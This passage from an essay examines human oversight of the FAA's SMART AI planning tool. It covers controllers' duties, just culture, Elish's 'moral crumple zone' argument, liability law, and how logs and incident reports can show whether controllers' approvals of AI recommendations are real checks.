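The United States has no aviation equivalent of Article 14, and the FAA relies mainly on general rules. Its handbook requires controllers to give first priority to separating aircraft and issuing safety alerts, and its safety management system requires staff to assess the risks of significant changes to the air traffic system. In a 2024 roadmap on AI safety, the agency proposed introducing AI gradually and treating it as a tool, not a person.

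A White House memorandum of April 2025 also required agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, monitor it, train its operators and ensure human oversight. AI counts as high-impact if it is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on matters such as safety. Whether SMART meets that definition is debatable. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* describes it as a tool to reduce delays, not to improve safety, but a tool for reducing delays can still affect safety by overloading a sector.

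The FAA both operates and regulates American air traffic control. A separate office within the agency oversees the controllers' organisation, but its staff answer to the same administrator who promotes SMART. Gaube and colleagues recommend a clear separation between compliance and operations, which strengthens the case for an outside audit, even if everyone in the oversight office does the job well.

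### A controller's duties and honest mistakes

European controllers need a licence and must regularly show that they are still competent. They must not work when they doubt that they can do so safely, and the authorities can suspend or revoke their licence. American rules require tower controllers to follow the FAA's procedures and provide a safe, orderly and fast flow of traffic. These duties still apply when software suggested the clearance. Holding a controller to them is fair if she had a real opportunity to check the plan, but less fair if the centre expected her to approve one every ten seconds.

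Aviation tries to separate honest mistakes from misconduct through a principle called just culture. Under a 2014 EU regulation, employers should not punish frontline staff for actions or decisions in keeping with their training and experience. The regulation does not protect gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. The aim is to get mistakes reported, because people who expect punishment tend to keep quiet. The FAA has a voluntary reporting programme for controllers based on a similar idea.

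Just culture protects a controller from her employer more reliably than from a prosecutor, because the EU regulation leaves national criminal law in force. After two airliners collided near Zagreb in 1976, killing 176 people, a Yugoslav court sentenced one controller to seven years in prison, although his centre was short of staff. He served a little over two years.

AI advice makes it harder to separate negligence from an acceptable mistake. If a centre trains controllers to accept advisories quickly, a controller who accepts a bad one has done what she was trained to do. If she clicks past a large warning that the data are ten minutes old, an employer might call it negligence. A controller may also face more blame for a failed override than for a failed acceptance, because overriding means rejecting the official tool. Suppose she expects three times as much blame for wrongly refusing a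 good plan as for wrongly accepting a bad one. To minimise blame, she would refuse only plans that she considers more than 75% likely to be bad, which is far too high a threshold when a bad plan could cause a collision.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral crumple zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system often takes the blame for its failure despite having had limited control over it. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples include Three Mile Island and Air France Flight 447, where operators received misleading or confusing information from the systems they were supposed to control. Gaube and colleagues cite her when they warn that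 overseers can become scapegoats.

Her argument holds even when the operator is partly to blame. The operators at Three Mile Island reduced the cooling, and the crew of Flight 447 mishandled the aircraft. She objects to stopping the explanation there, before anyone asks why the designers displayed a misleading reading or why the airline had not prepared the crew. A few famous accidents can show that explanations sometimes stop at the operator, but not how often they do.

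The aftermath of Überlingen both supports and limits her argument. In 2004, a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision killed the controller. But blame can extend beyond the nearest person when investigators trace the causes into an organisation. The German investigators had examined the management's tolerance of single-person night shifts, and in 2007 a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic company of negligent homicide for their part in the failures behind the collision.

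In American law, however, it may be easier to sue over a controller's mistake than over the decision to introduce a planning tool. People can sue the federal government over a controller's negligence, and the government, not the controller, pays any damages. But the law exempts many policy decisions, and in 1984 the Supreme Court applied that exemption to the way the FAA had chosen to check aircraft designs. A court might also exempt the decision to introduce a planning tool. A bereaved family would then have to prove that a controller or manager made a mistake, or try to sue the supplier, even if the main error was putting the tool into service too early.

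Controllers can answer for the part of a decision they controlled. If they never had to answer for accepting a plan, they might take less care. A controller who had two minutes and a clear warning can reasonably answer for accepting the plan. If the plan appeared with 13 seconds left, the questions should go to whoever designed the system to show it so late and whoever approved that design.

### What logs and incident reports can show

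Air traffic control is better placed than most fields to test Elish's argument in individual cases because it keeps so many records. Gaube and colleagues describe systems that log every action controllers take, including their conversations with pilots and supervisors. Investigators can use such records to reconstruct how much control a person had.

| Question after an incident | Useful record | What it cannot settle |
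|---|---|---|
| Did a warning appear? | A recording of the screen | Whether the controller noticed it |
| Was there time to act? | When the plan appeared, and the last moment at which a different clearance would have worked | How much attention other aircraft needed |
| Was refusing a real option? | Earlier refusals and how managers responded | Refusals that people did not dare to make |
| Would a colleague have caught the error? | Replays with other controllers | The pressure of the actual shift |

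The last row is a version of the "substitution test", used in just culture to judge whether a similarly qualified person would have acted the same way. If eight out of ten controllers accept the same bad plan in a replay, the true share of controllers who would accept it could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Even this imprecise result makes it hard to argue that the controller on duty was unusually careless.

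Logs can also make the crumple zone worse. An entry that says only "plan accepted, 14:32:07" shows that the controller accepted the plan, but not whether the display hid the problem. To be fair to the controller, the log also needs to include what was on the screen, how old the data was and how much time was left. Engineers have to set this up before an incident, because what was on the screen can't be recovered later if the system didn't record it.

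A long series of acceptances can show that oversight has stopped working even if nothing has gone wrong. Suppose 2% of a tool's plans are bad, and one office accepts 300 in a row. The chance that all 300 were good is about 0.2%, so the office has almost certainly accepted a bad plan. Response times can add to the evidence, because managers who approve plans within two seconds cannot be checking for side effects if that takes at least 15. But managers would have to make sure that nobody starts refusing good plans just to improve the statistics.

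Incident reports have a different gap, since people can report only what they notice, and a bad plan that happened to end well may go unreported. Reporting also depends on trust, which is why the allegations of retaliation over SMART deserve an investigation whether or not the tool is good. Employees who believe that criticism could harm their careers may stop writing reports, so a drop in reports may not mean there are fewer problems.

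The FAA could publish how many of SMART's recommendations the Washington specialists, the command centre and the local managers each stopped, and why. If the specialists stopped 8% and the local managers almost none, the managers' right to refuse might be mostly formal, or the specialists might have caught nearly all the bad recommendations. Auditors could find out by giving experienced local managers a sample of the rejected recommendations in a simulation, without telling them that the specialists had rejected these.
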